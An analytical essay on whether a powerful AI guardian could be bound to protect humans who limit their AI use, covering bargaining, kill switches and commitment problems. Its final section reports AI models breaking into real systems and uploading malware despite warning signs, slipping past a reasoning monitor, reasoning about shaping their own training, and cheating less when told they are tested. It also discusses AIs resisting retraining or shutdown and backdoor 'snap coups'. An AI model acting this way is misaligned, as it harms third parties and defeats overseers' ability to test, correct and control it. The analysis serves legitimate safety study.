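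American voters have some influence over whether the United States keeps its promises. Humans who limit their use of AI might have more influence over their guardian than Icelanders have over the United States, because some of them would be citizens of the guardian's country and could vote for the government that protected them. They could still be outvoted, as Okinawans have been.

The greater danger is that citizens would matter less to their own governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even dictatorships serve their people to some extent because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government that abuses the population they come from risks losing their loyalty. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. If most tax revenue came from AI and AI did most of the policing,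 every state could become more like that. Elections might continue, but governments would have less to fear from ignoring their citizens.

A human guardian with AI soldiers could therefore abandon or attack humans who limit their use of AI without first persuading many other people. AI would probably replace people in these jobs gradually, and laws could deliberately keep people in some of them. An AI guardian would have no citizens, so some part of it would have to fill the role of the soldier who refuses orders. The night-watchman proposal suggests dividing the work among several AIs that check one another.

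### A gap with limits

The United States was always far stronger than Iceland, but never stronger than all other countries together, and it risked losing an alliance over Greenland. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, sees this limit on power as the basis of cooperation in general. In a December 2025 talk, Millidge distinguished between being more powerful than any other agent and being more powerful than all the others combined. An agent that is only more powerful than any other has a reason to cooperate, because the others could form a coalition against it. Millidge thinks many competing AIs might develop something like human kindness and fairness for the same reason, provided their power stayed roughly equal.

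Those conditions might hold among AIs without helping people much. If *Against racing to AGI* is right that rivals can keep up with one another, no guardian would dominate all the others. But people who refused AI would fall further behind all of them. Coalitions of AIs would have reason to include anyone who added strength, and these people would add very little.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that deals between humans tend to work when neither side can be sure of winning a fight. This balance may not exist with very capable AI. In Mohseni's model, an AI that no longer needs people will leave them as well off as before only if they can destroy a large enough share of its potential output. If people need a tenth of the resources, they must be able to destroy more than a tenth of that output. People who could destroy a fifth would meet this threshold,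 but if the AI's capability then grew tenfold and their ability to do harm stayed the same, they could destroy only a fiftieth, too little to protect them.

Premise 4 is the weakest of the four. While AI still depends on people and several powers compete, a guardian, especially a state, would have reasons to behave well that resemble those of the United States. As AI becomes more independent, all five conditions weaken, usually together.

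### Concern by design

The best reply is that an AI guardian might not need these reasons. A state protects others mainly because it benefits, but engineers might be able to build an AI that cares about the people it protects whether or not they are useful. If they succeeded, the AI could keep protecting people who had nothing to offer it, no rival guardian to turn to and no way to hurt it.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has argued for something similar. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he predicted that capable AIs would soon try to stay alive and gain more control, according to Fortune (2025). He thought trying to dominate them would be futile, and proposed giving them something like maternal instincts. He considers a mother and her baby the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one.

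Mohseni agrees that care could replace leverage, but finds that the AI might have to care a great deal. Suppose an AI gives weight α to human welfare and 1 − α to its own goal. If it leaves people a share x of the resources, they have their earlier level of welfare, b, and the AI loses κx of its own output, where κ is what it can make from all the resources. The AI is better off doing this only if αb is greater than (1 − α)κx, so α has to be greater than κx/(κx + b).

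In Mohseni's formula, α is how much the AI cares and κ is its capability. If b is about 0.63 and x is one tenth, α must be above roughly 0.61 when κ is 10, 0.94 when κ is 100 and 0.99 when κ is 1,000. The exact numbers depend on the units, but in any units, the more an AI could do with the resources, the more it has to care to leave them alone. This assumes that its demand for resources keeps growing. If human productivity rose as fast as the AI's capability, people would need an ever smaller share and the required level of care would stop rising.

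The care also has to last as people copy and modify AIs. A variant that gives nothing to humans keeps more for itself and may spread faster. In the model, caring variants survive only if the expected punishment for selfish ones is at least as large as the share the caring ones give away. Suppose that share is 10 per cent, and monitors catch half of the selfish variants and confiscate 30 per cent of their resources. The expected punishment is 15 per cent, which is enough. If the monitors catch only 30 per cent, it falls to 9 per cent and the selfish variants spread. If the monitors are AIs from the same population and catch half at first, the system breaks down once a third of all the AIs are selfish.

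*Eigenism* (2026) offers a reason for AIs to care about humans even if they were not designed to. Every AI will eventually be an outdated model surrounded by stronger successors. An AI that disposes of humans because they are weak damages its reputation, because it shows other AIs how it might treat them. This resembles the argument that a guarantor keeps its word to a minor ally because its other allies are watching. It would work only if AIs saw people as partners of the same kind as themselves, since farmers did not lose their neighbours' trust when they replaced their horses with tractors.

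An AI guardian built to care about humans is still the best hope for people who would have no leverage, and that care could make it more dependable than any state has been. But Costa Rica, Iceland and Japan provide almost no evidence that this would work, because the United States did not protect them out of selfless concern. The case for relying on such a guardian would depend on whether engineers could produce that concern and whether anyone could make it binding.

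An AI guardian might also be the wrong kind of protection for people who limit their use of AI to keep control of their own affairs, because they could never dismiss it. Hinton prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother", as TechCentral.ie quotes him. Iceland, by contrast, can end its defence agreement with the United States. A mother also decides a great deal for her baby, which is tolerable partly because the baby grows up, but these people would not outgrow their guardian.

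## Binding a guardian that nobody could resist

People could not hold a guardian to its word if they had no way to dismiss it. A guardian stronger than everyone else combined could promise to protect restrained humans and later decide that it would rather have their land. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides might gain from a promise that held, but the side that makes it will later have a reason to break it, and the other side can foresee this.

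The United States could have lost bases or other allies by breaking its word, but a guardian that nobody could resist would risk neither. People would therefore have to secure the guardian's promise while they still had something to bargain with, or engineers would have to build the promise into it.

The closest case in current writing is a country that will not have the most advanced AI. Such a country has an army, diplomats and perhaps a chip industry to bargain with. Restrained humans would have less, so if the country could not secure a binding promise, they probably couldn't either.

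### The Vassal's Wager

A weaker country can back one superpower in the race to superintelligence and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty. Analysts who have modelled the race call this the Vassal's Wager. In their model, once AI does most of the research that improves AI, the leading country's advantage can only grow, until that country can overpower everyone else.

The bet succeeds only if the superpower builds superintelligence before its rivals, keeps control of it, and avoids a devastating war with a rival that attacks because it expects to lose the race. The superpower must then choose to leave its ally alone, although nothing forces it to. If each of these four conditions had an 80 per cent chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were, the chance of meeting all four would be only about 41 per cent. The weaker country can help a little with the first by supplying chips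 or money, but it has hardly any say in the rest.

The analysts add that even if everything went well, the country would have no recourse if the superpower later violated its sovereignty. Korea was in much the same position in 1904, when it accepted Japan's guarantee while Japanese troops were already in Seoul.

Countries might still rely on such a guardian because they have no better option. *Collections* (2023), an essay that draws on Rome's conquest of Italy, argues that most states gain from opposing the strongest power while they have a chance of containing it. Once that fails, each does better to support that power and hope to survive as a client with some autonomy. If the power weakens, its clients turn against it just as quickly. This risk gives an ordinary empire some reason to treat its clients tolerably, but a state with superintelligence might never weaken and so might not have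 that reason.

Backing a superpower can work well while it still needs partners. Chatham House, a London research institute, cites the United Arab Emirates, which used its money, energy and location to get into the American data-centre industry and gain access to advanced AI models. The institute calls the country "a valued partner, not a vassal state". That seems fair today, but the bet is on how the United States would treat the country if it no longer needed Emirati money.

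Access can also end suddenly. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a June 2026 US export-control directive that required Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

The superpower's own political system may not protect its allies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups", in which an engineer or a hacker puts a backdoor into a superintelligence and uses it to seize power. Any group in control of such a system could also ignore elections and courts. An ally might then depend on people who had never promised to defend it.

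### Forethought's two stages

Forethought's May 2026 plan for middle powers tries to improve on the wager. In the first stage, these countries keep enough economic and military power that the United States continues to need them. In the second, they use that power to have superintelligence designed to refuse to crush other countries. Forethought thinks success at either stage would be enough.

The first stage depends on middle powers buying frontier AI on the same terms as American companies. AI creates value only in combination with factories, skilled people and suppliers, most of which are outside the United States. If AI companies also compete on price, much of the gain could go to other countries. To deter anyone from cutting them off, middle powers would host data centres in return for guaranteed access, adopt AI widely and buy large stakes in the companies. Restrained humans would struggle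 to gain much of this leverage, because they would be poor customers.

The United States might still change its mind once it had superintelligence and no longer needed its allies' chips. Forethought therefore suggests that middle powers eventually demand kill switches on American data centres, so they could destroy the centres if they lost access. Another option is to put the centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space. Middle powers with nuclear weapons would also keep the ability to retaliate after a first strike, to strengthen their bargaining position.

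A kill switch would not have to be certain to work, because the formula for deterring an attacker applies here too. If breaking the promise were worth 10 to the United States and keeping its data centres were worth 100, it would keep its word as long as it saw more than about a 9 per cent chance of losing them. But if it built backup centres out of reach and stood to lose only 5, that chance would have to exceed about 67 per cent. A superintelligence might also find a way to disable the switch. And the allies would have to be willing to attack a nuclear power over access to software, and Washington might reasonably doubt that they were.

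Nuclear threats are even less suitable, because AI improves in many small steps and a government would struggle to say which one justified a nuclear war.

### Why waiting weakens the weaker side

Forethought advises middle powers to press for the second stage from the start, because the United States will pull further ahead while they wait. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an American or Chinese AI programme today by withholding chips or the machines that make them, but a superpower could probably replace those supplies within several years.

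Brookings agrees that the United States and its allies depend on each other but warns against using this as a threat, since that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. Forethought's plan relies on such a threat, because the countries must be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. The Brookings advice is better if the United States will need its allies for decades. If it will need them for only five more years, patience would waste most of their leverage, although an open threat might make Washington hurry to replace them.

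In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, the policy researcher Anton Leicht said he thinks the only sure protection for middle powers is to build their own frontier model, at a cost of roughly $500 billion over four years. Every six months of delay would add about $100 billion, so waiting two years would raise the cost to $900 billion. The project would also need some three million advanced American chips and, at least at first, American coding agents, and the United States could withhold both. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen.

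Middle powers would have more leverage if they acted together, but each can gain by making its own deal, as the Emirates did. Washington may also discourage them from forming a group. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, about Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains. The draft tells recipients they cannot combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Reuters could not find out whether the department would send it.

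The Vassal's Wager paper favours using the leverage to stop anyone from building superintelligence instead. It proposes a treaty that would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. Penalties for countries that pursue dangerous research would rise from export controls to complete economic isolation. The treaty would remove the need to trust a guardian, but it would also have to happen early. The paper accepts that even complete isolation might not stop a superpower that thought total victory was near.

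### A promise that its maker cannot revoke

In the second stage, superintelligence would help the United States grow as rich as it liked but would refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Those countries would fall far behind the United States economically, though their citizens could still be very rich by today's standards.

In Forethought's optimistic case, the United States would give up little by binding itself, because controlling other countries is not one of its important goals. In return, those countries would trade with it, leave its data centres alone and not threaten nuclear war. Washington's recent demand for Greenland suggests that some American leaders value the option of such control more than Forethought assumes.

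The pessimistic case is that the promise would be hard to make binding. The treaties that protect Iceland and Japan let the guarantor leave after giving notice, but this promise would be worth little if the United States could escape it. The American government would have to be unable to retrain the AI, switch it off, build a stronger one, change the law or send the army to destroy the data centres. Forethought concedes that Americans might think it insane to hand over so much political and military power permanently.

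Other countries could not easily check that this had happened, whereas Iceland could count the fighter planes at Keflavík. They would have to inspect how the AI was trained and also establish that no group of people and other AIs could overpower it, which Forethought compares to working out who would win a civil war.

Forethought expects any handover to be gradual, with no clear point after which people could no longer take back control. A gradual handover might be easier for American voters to accept. But neither a protected state nor the United States would know when the United States could no longer go back on its promise.

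If nobody can change the night watchman AI, nobody can correct its mistakes, such as a slightly wrong idea of what counts as interference. Letting the major powers correct it would make the people it protects depend on those powers. The AI's promise of protection becomes less binding as the AI becomes easier to correct.

A weaker kind of commitment might come from habit. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour of today's models may carry over to much stronger ones without anyone deciding that it should. Developers train new models partly on text written by older ones. Experiments suggest that such text can pass on a model's intentions even after researchers remove every example of the model acting on them. Companies are also reluctant to rewrite guidelines they have tested in billions of interactions, and the public might object if an AI that had been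 impartial began to favour a government.

Under Forethought's plan, middle powers would demand early on that powerful military AI obey international law, and such a rule might become awkward to drop. But the essay on stickiness predicts that developers could change narrow, easily noticed behaviours by training on contrary examples. Refusing to help attack Denmark is such a behaviour, so a determined government could probably remove it.

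### When humans and AI could keep a peace

Forethought's plan is mainly about a state that commands AI. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers AIs that pursue their own goals and asks whether humans could avoid fighting them. Goldstein uses the bargaining model of war, in which two sides compete for a fixed stock of resources. A war destroys a fraction d of the resources, and the winner takes the rest. A side with a chance p of winning expects p(1 − d) from a war, and the other side expects (1 − p)(1 − d).

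If war would destroy a share d of the resources two sides are dividing, together they expect only 1 − d from fighting, so some peaceful division is better for both. For example, if their chances of winning are equal and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each expects 0.4 of the original total from fighting. Both should prefer any deal that gives each more than 0.4.

The deal can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent while humans put theirs at 60 per cent. The AI then expects 0.56 from a war and humans expect 0.48, and together these exceed the total there is to share. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought a war of this kind, and both sides would have reason to bluff.

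A deal can also fail because one side is growing stronger. Suppose the resources available today are worth 1 and those available later are worth 3. A war now would be even and would decide who gets both, so humans expect half of 4, less a fifth lost in the fighting, which is 1.6. If they keep the peace, their chance of winning a later war falls to 10 per cent. The AI will then offer them no more than they could expect from that war, which is 0.24 (a tenth of 3, less a fifth). Even if the AI gave them everything today, peace would be worth only 1.24 to them, so they have a reason to attack now.

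If the AI could bind itself to share equally in both periods, each side would get 2 instead of the 1.6 it expects from a war, and an opponent that trusted the promise would have less reason to strike first. This is the best reason to think that a future guardian, or a state building one, might accept limits in advance. But it applies only while the opponent can still do serious harm. Restrained humans might never have had that ability, in which case they would depend on someone stronger to bargain for them.

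Goldstein points out that an off switch for binding an AI is especially hard to bargain over because it changes who is stronger. An AI that accepts one becomes weaker at once and has to trust the people who control the switch. Kill switches on American data centres would raise the same difficulty, since allies could use them to make other demands.

Goldstein's third obstacle is a lack of focal points, the obvious lines that opposing sides can both recognise without first agreeing on them. Schelling's examples include shorelines and the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. Such lines help keep wars limited, partly because each side has something similar to lose. AIs may have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in exchange for the safety of human ones.

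A promise of protection needs clear lines too. An invader of Iceland would have to cross its shoreline, but AI systems that slowly outbid restrained humans for land and energy would cross no such line, and a guardian could argue for years about whether those humans had lost its protection. A promise of reserved land would be easier to check than a promise of a decent standard of living.

Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, and letting them own property or take part in democratic politics. Some of these might help secure a promise of protection, but limiting AI's growth conflicts with having a guardian, because a guardian must be strong enough to hold back every rival.

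The analysis covers AIs roughly as powerful as humanity. Goldstein notes that models of strategic conflict do not apply to people stepping on ant-hills. If an AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1 per cent of the resources, humans could expect to get about 1 per cent of the resources by fighting, and the AI would give up at most about 2 per cent to avoid the war. A peaceful bargain would still be possible, but it would be worth almost nothing to humans. People would have to use Goldstein's remedies before an AI became that strong.

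### How present AI systems behave under pressure

If bargaining can't bind a guardian, people would have to rely on its design. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real and kept pursuing their task even when this could cause harm.

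In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Researchers later restarted the model from points during the incident and gave it stronger evidence that it was on the real internet. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

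Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task, and it thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The research organisation METR is investigating independently. A guardian could fail in a similar way without rejecting its promise if it persuaded itself that an attack was not an attack, much as leaders use loose treaty wording to avoid sending troops. People watching it might be persuaded too. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

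Training may also fail to correct a model's bad goals. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes tests of a Chinese language model carried out for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Without prompting, the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect its later training and so shape future models. In the paper's examples, it seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals could reason in the same way, behave well during training so that nobody changed those goals, and pursue them afterwards.

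A promise built into a guardian binds the guardian's owners only if they cannot train it away, so the guardian would have to resist retraining, which is what Højmark and Newman worry about. The same resistance would protect a bad goal as well as a good promise, so engineers would have to know which they had built before they lost the ability to change it.

They may not be able to learn this from tests, because a good result is less reassuring if a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested. In November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated 34 per cent of the time on a task, but only 7 per cent when told, in one added line, that the task was part of a benchmark measuring its behaviour. The previous version's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment was small, and peralice calls the findings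 tentative.

This evidence does not show whether a guardian would keep its promise. The guardian would be a different system, probably trained by different methods, and the fall from 80 to 30 per cent suggests that engineers can reduce some of these faults. Good behaviour by present models would not show it either. People can still retrain them or switch them off, so an AI that cared about people might behave exactly like one that was waiting until it could act freely. A guardian's promise would matter most once nobody could stop it, and testers cannot safely create that situation. Anthropic's tests before release had not covered even a much simpler one, a practice exercise with signs of both simulation and the real internet.
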